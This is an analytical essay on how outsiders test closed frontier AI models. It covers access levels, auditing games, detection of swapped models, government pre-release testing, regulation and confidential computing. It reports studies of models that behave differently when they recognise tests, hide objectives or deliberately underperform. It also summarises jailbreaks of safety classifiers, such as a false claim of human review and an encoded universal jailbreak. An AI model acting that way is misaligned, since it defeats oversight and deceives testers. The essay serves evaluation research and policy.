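More access can make rare failures easier to measure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper, points out that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's behaviour directly instead of sampling it. For example, if a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probability of every token in that answer can multiply those probabilities to get the rate in one pass. The result covers only that exact wording, so it is a minimum for the risk. The method also requires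 the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't choose, which most commercial APIs no longer provide.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer assume this. Several leading models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

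A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then acted covertly. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

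A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of recognition in the model's activations in 6.5% of cases but in its written reasoning in only 0.8%. A tester who could only read the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. If the developer hides the reasoning from distillers and the tester therefore sees only the final answer, the tester would have even less evidence.

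*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models against scheming, covert behaviour fell but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models recognising that they are being tested.

These rates are hard to compare between models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real conversations, and found that the models' ranking can change depending on which model wrote the real conversations. A prompt that helps one model recognize tests well can do hardly better than chance with another.

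Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume recognition affects every black-box result. This goes beyond the evidence, since the measured rates are mostly low and vary by test. Apollo Research would also benefit from the access it recommends. But even partial recognition weakens the statistics. If a model recognises 90% of the 10,000 prompts as tests and behaves well on those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only 1,000 tests count and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. The tester usually doesn't know what percentage the model recognises.

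### Auditors compared by access

Researchers can test the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In one such test at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. In later, more systematic comparisons, white-box methods didn't always perform best.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model knew a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. The best method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender but worked less well for the secret word.

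Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. When the auditor asks about the secret directly, the model can refuse without using the secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the secret word was far easier to recover from the activations. The researchers traced this to overly narrow training data and added unrelated conversations to make the test more realistic.

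In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
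|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

On the easiest group of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

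More access can't reduce what an ideal auditor can find, because the auditor can ignore the extra access. The agent did worse with some white-box tools because they distracted it. When researchers steered a model towards honesty, for instance, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The results therefore reflect how well one agent used the tools available in early 2026, and white-box access may be able to achieve more.

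"Black-box" here also includes more access than most customers get. An ordinary chat API puts every message into the chat format, so a customer can't ask the model to continue raw text or to write the user's side of the conversation. Without those methods or prefilling, an outside tester's result is closer to the 35.5% in the top row.

The task may also have been easier for white-box methods than it would be in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning like theirs leaves clear traces, while a behaviour that emerges over the whole of training may be more diffuse.

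Black-box methods failed in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. Another team had 160 working hours to identify those two from the models' answers and activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. It was then allowed to fine-tune the models, and after another 80 hours it classified two correctly. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

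The score understates how useful fine-tuning was. Training on a single correct answer to a task restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on the tasks where one of them was underperforming. Some honest models also improved, which led to false accusations. Fine-tuning was therefore better at revealing what a model could do than at showing whether it had been hiding that ability, but the ability matters more to a tester who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

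### Is it the same model?

The auditors in these games knew they had the right model, but a customer who tests an API can't be sure the next request will go to the same model. A provider might quietly switch to a smaller or compressed version to save money, and a developer might update the model after a red team has finished testing it.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider's answers come from the same probability distribution as the advertised model's, and the tester looks for evidence against it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes such a test for open-weight models. The tester uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to each prompt, then ranks the provider's answer among them. If the provider's answer comes from the same model, every rank should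 be equally likely.

Honest providers cause difficulties because they use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such differences from real substitution. For each answer, it calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over the answer's tokens. Here s is how surprising a token is to the advertised model, H is the average surprise that the model expects at that point, and σ² is the variance. An answer from the advertised model should have a z near 0. Settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the sampling temperature (a measure of randomness) at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and compares the count with what honest settings produce.

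With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. In one setting with longer answers, the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, and the method never detected it at that rate. It detected the same older model from another provider 69% of the time, so the way a provider runs a substitute can prevent detection.

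Both methods need the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use either one to check a closed model, even though they depend most on the provider's word there. They can repeat a fixed set of prompts and look for changes in the answers, but a change might come from a new filter or setting rather than a different model. Without a trusted copy to compare against, they also can't tell whether they were given the advertised model to begin with.

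### After something goes wrong

Secrecy also limits what investigators can establish after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an invented example in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection or a change to the model.

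| Investigator | Evidence available | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Weights, fine-tuning data and training records | Poisoned fine-tuning examples probably caused the behaviour (high confidence) |
| The financial firm | Prompts, logs, stored documents and records of tool use | The corrupted document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour (medium confidence) |
| An outside regulator | Answers, times and the reported version number | The assistant behaved harmfully again and again, but the cause could be in the model or its inputs (low confidence) |

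By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the regulator can't repeat the harmful behaviour on the original version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model, settings and retrieved documents produced a given output.

Some evidence, such as the model's activations, may last only for a single request, and the full text that the model read is lost unless someone logged it. The weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most, but the developer has them, so outsiders must rely on the party that may be to blame. The EU AI Act will help a little by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically, but logs don't show whether someone poisoned the training data. Nobody has yet tested the paper's proposed procedure on a range of real investigations.

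### Testing from the attacker's position

Supporters of black-box testing reply that most attackers have no more access than an outside tester does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, and that black-box results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. White-box tests of a bare model can miss faults in the filters and routing around it. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

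The reply is strongest for jailbreaks and injections through a public API. It is weaker for backdoors, because the attacker knows the trigger and the tester doesn't, and for theft, because the attacker then has the weights. If a model recognises tests, that also weakens the claim that the results reflect ordinary use.

Even when both sides have the same access, attackers usually have more time. Suppose finding a particular jailbreak takes an average of 1,000 hours of skilled work, with the same chance of success in every hour. A red team with 160 hours has an 85% chance of missing it:

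e^(−160/1,000) ≈ 0.85

If 500 attackers each spend 20 hours looking for a flaw, one of them will almost certainly find it. Real attackers repeat one another's failed attempts, so this example exaggerates their advantage, but a red team would still need far more hours to match them.

More access could make up for some of the missing time. If having the weights made the red team's search ten times faster, its chance of finding the jailbreak would rise from 15% to 80%. The real gain might be much smaller, since AuditBench suggests that tools help less when agents use them badly.

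So it matters whom the developer keeps out. Withholding weights from the public denies attackers a great deal, but withholding them from a trustworthy tester protects the model only against a leak. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The case for secrecy is weakest for training data, because attackers can poison the data without seeing it, while testers need access to search it for poison.

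## Who gets to test closed models, and on what terms?

The developers of closed models mostly choose their own testers. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI, test models before and after release. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, work under an agreement with the developer. Independent researchers use ordinary accounts. The usual terms are as follows:

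| | Government institutes | Evaluators under agreement | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, sometimes the design of the filters | Unreleased models, sometimes hidden reasoning and internal data | What any customer sees |
| For how long | Days or weeks before a release, then continuing work | Usually one to three weeks per model | From release until the account closes |
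| Who can hold back findings | Often the developer, through review or redaction | Often the developer, through review, approval or redaction | Nobody in advance |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Donors or the developer | The researcher, sometimes with free credits |

Companies differ in how much access they give outside testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in 2025. OpenAI and xAI had given outside testers a version of a model without refusal training. Google DeepMind had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off, and it paid its evaluators but did not name them. At all three companies, the deepest access was through an API, so no tester could examine the weights. The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although anyone can download most of their models.

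### A few days before launch

Pre-release testers often have very little time. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Michael Chen used Claude to research the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, and spot-checked the results. The figures for Claude models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 come from the developers' system cards, and the other two come from METR's reports.

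| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
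| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. UK AISI had three business days for Claude Opus 4.6. METR came closest to that period with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

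A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It decided against giving a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

These figures may not be typical, since many developers don't disclose how long their testers had. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, xAI reported giving a tester more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind three to five weeks. The tested version can also differ from the one customers get.

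Some testers have since gained deeper access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw reasoning that customers don't see. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government has also extended CAISI's testing of unreleased models to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Among other risks, CAISI looks at whether adversaries might corrupt the data used to train American models.

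Evaluators have also begun to test developers' internal systems without waiting for a new model. METR's *Updates* list two such projects from 2026, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. In each, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities.

### The flaw that a patch could not fix

The best public example of what deep access can achieve comes from government testing of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for help with weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave both institutes:

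- Prototypes of the classifiers, before customers had them.
- Versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected.
- The design of the safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, and the detailed rules on which requests to block.
- The classifiers' scores, as the testers worked.

The range of versions let the testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence, which was easier than attacking all the layers at once. The unprotected model also showed them what a fully harmful answer looked like, so they could measure how much of it an attack recovered. The scores showed whether a blocked attempt had come closer to getting through.

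Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers over many months, at times in daily contact with Anthropic. They found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that the usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response, because it decided that blocking only this attack would leave similar ones open.

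The company did not say what the new structure was, but the institutes' findings may have led to its later system, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt.

An earlier bug bounty found less. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the original test of the prototype, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions, which made it harder to attack, and because the institutes employ specialists.

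Outside testers also proved useful to OpenAI in the same year. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought nobody could exploit. Combined with a prompt injection, the weaknesses let an attacker take over another user's agent about half the time, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, as Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

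It is unclear whether the institutes could look for poisoned data. CyberScoop reports that the companies gave them access to training data as well as models and classifiers, but Anthropic's own list of what it shared doesn't include training data.

### What evaluators may publish

The developer's control over publication matters much more when an assessment is meant for the public than when testing is meant to fix a flaw. Only the developer has to see the evidence to fix a flaw, but a public assessment has to convince people who saw none of it.

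Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study was one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI company so far, though it did not test for vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

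Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls METR's access "employee-like". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still could not freely use internal systems or unreleased models.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

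METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves, which matters because the public evidence is ambiguous. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The hidden evidence might make the central estimate more convincing, but METR says much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

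The same access led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's account. After reading a private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report alone would have given METR less reason to question Anthropic's account.

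Redaction doesn't always hide so much. In October 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that, on balance, the company's stated reasons justified its redactions.

Other agreements give the developer a veto. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies could veto the report, but each could redact its own confidential information. Each could also leave the project without a public announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

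METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It rarely challenged redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and evaluators rarely disclose such pressures. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a company depends on that company for access to the next model. METR can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in 2026, but smaller evaluators may not be able to.

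Developers have reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access, because an evaluator can leak secrets or have them stolen. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models. In May, others probed METR's servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename.

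### Testing with an ordinary account

A researcher who has no agreement with the developer can usually publish whatever she finds in a released model. But her testing may break the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the developer can close her account.

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that developers' enforcement systems sometimes suspended researchers for doing evaluations, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. Researchers also had to pay for queries unless the company gave them credits. Developers chose who received credits or special access, so they could favour research that suited them.

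Testers who break the terms can also be sued or, in the US, charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how much it protects someone who tests a model for racist answers, since such answers aren't a security flaw in the usual sense.

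*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Researchers need the second promise as well as the first because an automatic filter can otherwise end a study before anyone considers whether it was legitimate.

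A bug bounty gives researchers permission to test and pays them for what they find, but only for the kinds of flaws the company chooses to include. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that existing programmes might offer so little legal protection that researchers are still deterred.

Anthropic's defences against distillation have since made ordinary accounts less useful for research.

A researcher who reports a flaw properly may still reach only one of the affected companies. Jailbreaks often work on several developers' models, and a flaw in an open-weight model can spread to every product built on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone who needs it. Software security has had shared identifiers for known vulnerabilities since 1999.

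AI flaws fit this system less well. A software company can usually fix a bug before the details become public, but an AI developer may be unable to fix a jailbreak fully, and each additional recipient of a report could leak it. Companies also need to agree on how serious a flaw is. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a reported jailbreak, and the dispute contributed to an order that took two models off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the two sides then began working on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are.

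### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming specific attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have suitable protection against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a plan to simplify EU digital law, which moves the date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

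A separate rule has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act itself doesn't say that outsiders must do the testing. The Code of Practice adds this for companies that sign it, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did and Meta refused to do. A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or it can't find any after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists what evaluators should get:

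- Adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, logits, hidden reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information, such as relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.
- Enough time, computing power and engineering support.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. This keeps the questions usable for later tests.

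The full list would go far beyond black-box access. But the Code presents its items as examples, so a company can argue that an API is adequate for its model. RUSI points out that evaluators and developers still don't agree on what adequate access means.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers than any contracted evaluator. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine developers, and RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give it access voluntarily because it is their regulator.

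### The rules in the United States

Testing in the United States remains voluntary, and its terms are mostly secret. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine certain advanced models before anyone else outside the company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that this early access can last up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders can't check whether the government applies it consistently. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

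The government also showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers and restored them on 1 July. The order made no exception for testers in allied countries, so it would also have shut out UK AISI's staff. A developer that has just lost a product for three weeks may feel that it has to agree to the next request for voluntary testing.

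In November, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The proposal also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules.

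The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Unlike METR, these evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation. They could also follow a model through training instead of receiving it a week before launch. The public would benefit less if the government kept their findings as secret as its current testing terms.

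### Systems that even the developer can't see

Military use falls outside most of these arrangements. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The developer of a model on a classified network may be unable to read its prompts, answers or logs, and without them can't check whether the model's safeguards work there.

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a red team that would test AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions. Laboratory experiments have shown that poisoning and adversarial examples work, but they provide little evidence of whether an enemy could use them against a moving vehicle whose operators are also dealing with radio jamming and ordinary hacking. A military red team can combine all of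 these attacks. It can also test the actual system, which a civilian evaluator with an API account can't.

The war with Iran in 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish a model's role after something goes wrong. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

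The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Anthropic has the weights and training records, but the military or its contractors would hold any record of what the model read and wrote that day. An investigator would need access to both sets of material to distinguish a faulty model from bad intelligence or a human mistake. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

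## How can a model be tested without being disclosed?

A tester can learn from a model's weights or training data without taking a copy away. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that any such arrangement has to protect both sides. The developer wants to keep its trade secrets, and the tester wants to hide its questions from the developer because a model trained on them can pass the test without being safe.

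### Access in steps

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels, which combine access to the model with information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions without safety training, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design of the filters | At least 20 | Minor updates |
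| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and training with a custom loss | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the test results |

Even AL1 gives testers far more access than customers get. In the proposal, AL2 is clearly within reach but AL3 is experimental, because outside testers had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. A tester who has all the documents but no weights will still struggle to find a backdoor, and one who has the weights for only a week can't do much with them.

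RUSI examined the security risks of third-party access in three workshops in late 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the results in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. They rate a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that access.

| What the tester can do | Risks rated high | Some ways to reduce them |
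|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Jailbreaks | Time-limited access, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental leaks | Machines that block exports, encrypted processing |
| Change the model | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Isolated fine-tuning, credentials that expire automatically |
| See the training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental leaks | Need-to-know approval, differential privacy |

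These ratings are expert judgements, and they don't show how much risk a tester adds. Any customer can look for jailbreaks in a released model, so a tester who does the same adds almost no risk. Access to an unreleased version without safeguards adds much more. Fine-tuning counts as changing the model, so some of the most serious risks begin at AL2. The developer can avoid most of the tampering risk by giving the tester a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

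### Working on the developer's machines

The simplest way to protect the weights is to bring the tester to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one company considers buying another. A tester might bring a backdoor scanner, run it on a machine without an internet connection, and leave with a page of results that the developer has checked. But the developer may be able to watch the test, and auditors who visit several companies could carry knowledge of one company's methods to another.

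Remote testers can use an interface that returns internal measurements but never the weights. The tester sends a prompt and requests, for example, the activations at one layer or the gradient of an answer. The developer's server runs the model, checks that the output is within agreed limits, and sends it back. For fine-tuning, the tester uploads examples and gets permission to query the resulting model.

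Such an interface can still leak weights if it returns too much. Suppose it reveals both the input x and the output y of a layer that calculates y = W·x. If x has d numbers, the tester needs d independent inputs. Placing them side by side in a matrix X, and the outputs in a matrix Y, gives

W = Y·X⁻¹

In a model like LLaMA 7B, d is 4,096 for many layers, so activations from about ten pages of text could be enough to recover a whole layer, apart from rounding errors.

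The server can instead keep the activations and return only a summary, such as how accurately a classifier can predict the user's politics from them. It can also cap the total output across all of a tester's queries, so that the tester can't get around the cap by asking again. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of results can contain at most 0.13% of it. But the number of layers and the hidden dimension fit into a few bytes, so a cap protects the weights much better than the architecture.

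*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes such an interface, with controls on everything that leaves it. The paper describes the underlying secure hardware as ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

### Machines that neither side can look into

Confidential computing protects data even from the owner of the machine that processes it. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how it convinces outsiders that it is running the right software:

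1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. It signs these hashes together with a random number from the user, which shows that the report is new.
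4. The user compares the hashes with those of software it trusts, and sends its data only if all of them match.

This process is called attestation. A matching hash is useful only if the user, or someone the user trusts, can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, the user knows that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method to test a proprietary model with secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies the model as a version of Gemini Flash Lite. AVERI tested it with reserved prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

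The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Trask and colleagues published no scores or total cost. Their figure for the extra computing, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia's 2023 documentation. In their experience, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. CAISI plans to use software from OpenMined, the nonprofit that coordinated the pilot, to develop voluntary standards.

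The pilot's guarantee was weaker than the method allows. Isaac and colleagues say that Google could not see the prompts, but AVERI had to trust Google for part of that assurance. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Gemini's code remained hidden and unchecked because rewriting it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not build an exact copy of the operating system.

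Confidential computing slows a model more when testers read its internals than when they only collect its answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Confidential computing added 6.7% to the running time in normal use and 33.4% when the testers also recorded activations. The recording tool makes the processor send the graphics chips many small instructions, and the machine has to encrypt each exchange.

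The tool is slow even without encryption. In another set of timings from the same tests, recording activations increased the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and encryption then raised it to 2.168, almost five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, expect a better-designed tool to avoid some of this slowdown. An earlier prototype that ran benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing on a CPU, according to *Attestable Audits* (2025).

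Hardware flaws are a more serious problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports, and could also undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it matters most when the host has a reason to cheat, as a developer testing its own model might. Using a data centre that neither party controls would reduce this risk.

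### A published hash and a mathematical proof

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in hardware. A developer can commit itself to one model by publishing a hash of its weights w and a random number r:

c = H(w, r)

Nobody can feasibly find other weights that give the same hash. The random number stops outsiders from using the hash to confirm a guess, such as that a supposedly new model is an unaltered copy of a public one. An auditor who later sees the weights and the random number can check them against the hash. But the hash doesn't show which model answered a particular prompt.

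A zero-knowledge proof can. For a prompt x and an answer y, the developer proves the statement

"I know w and r such that H(w, r) = c and M(w, x) = y"

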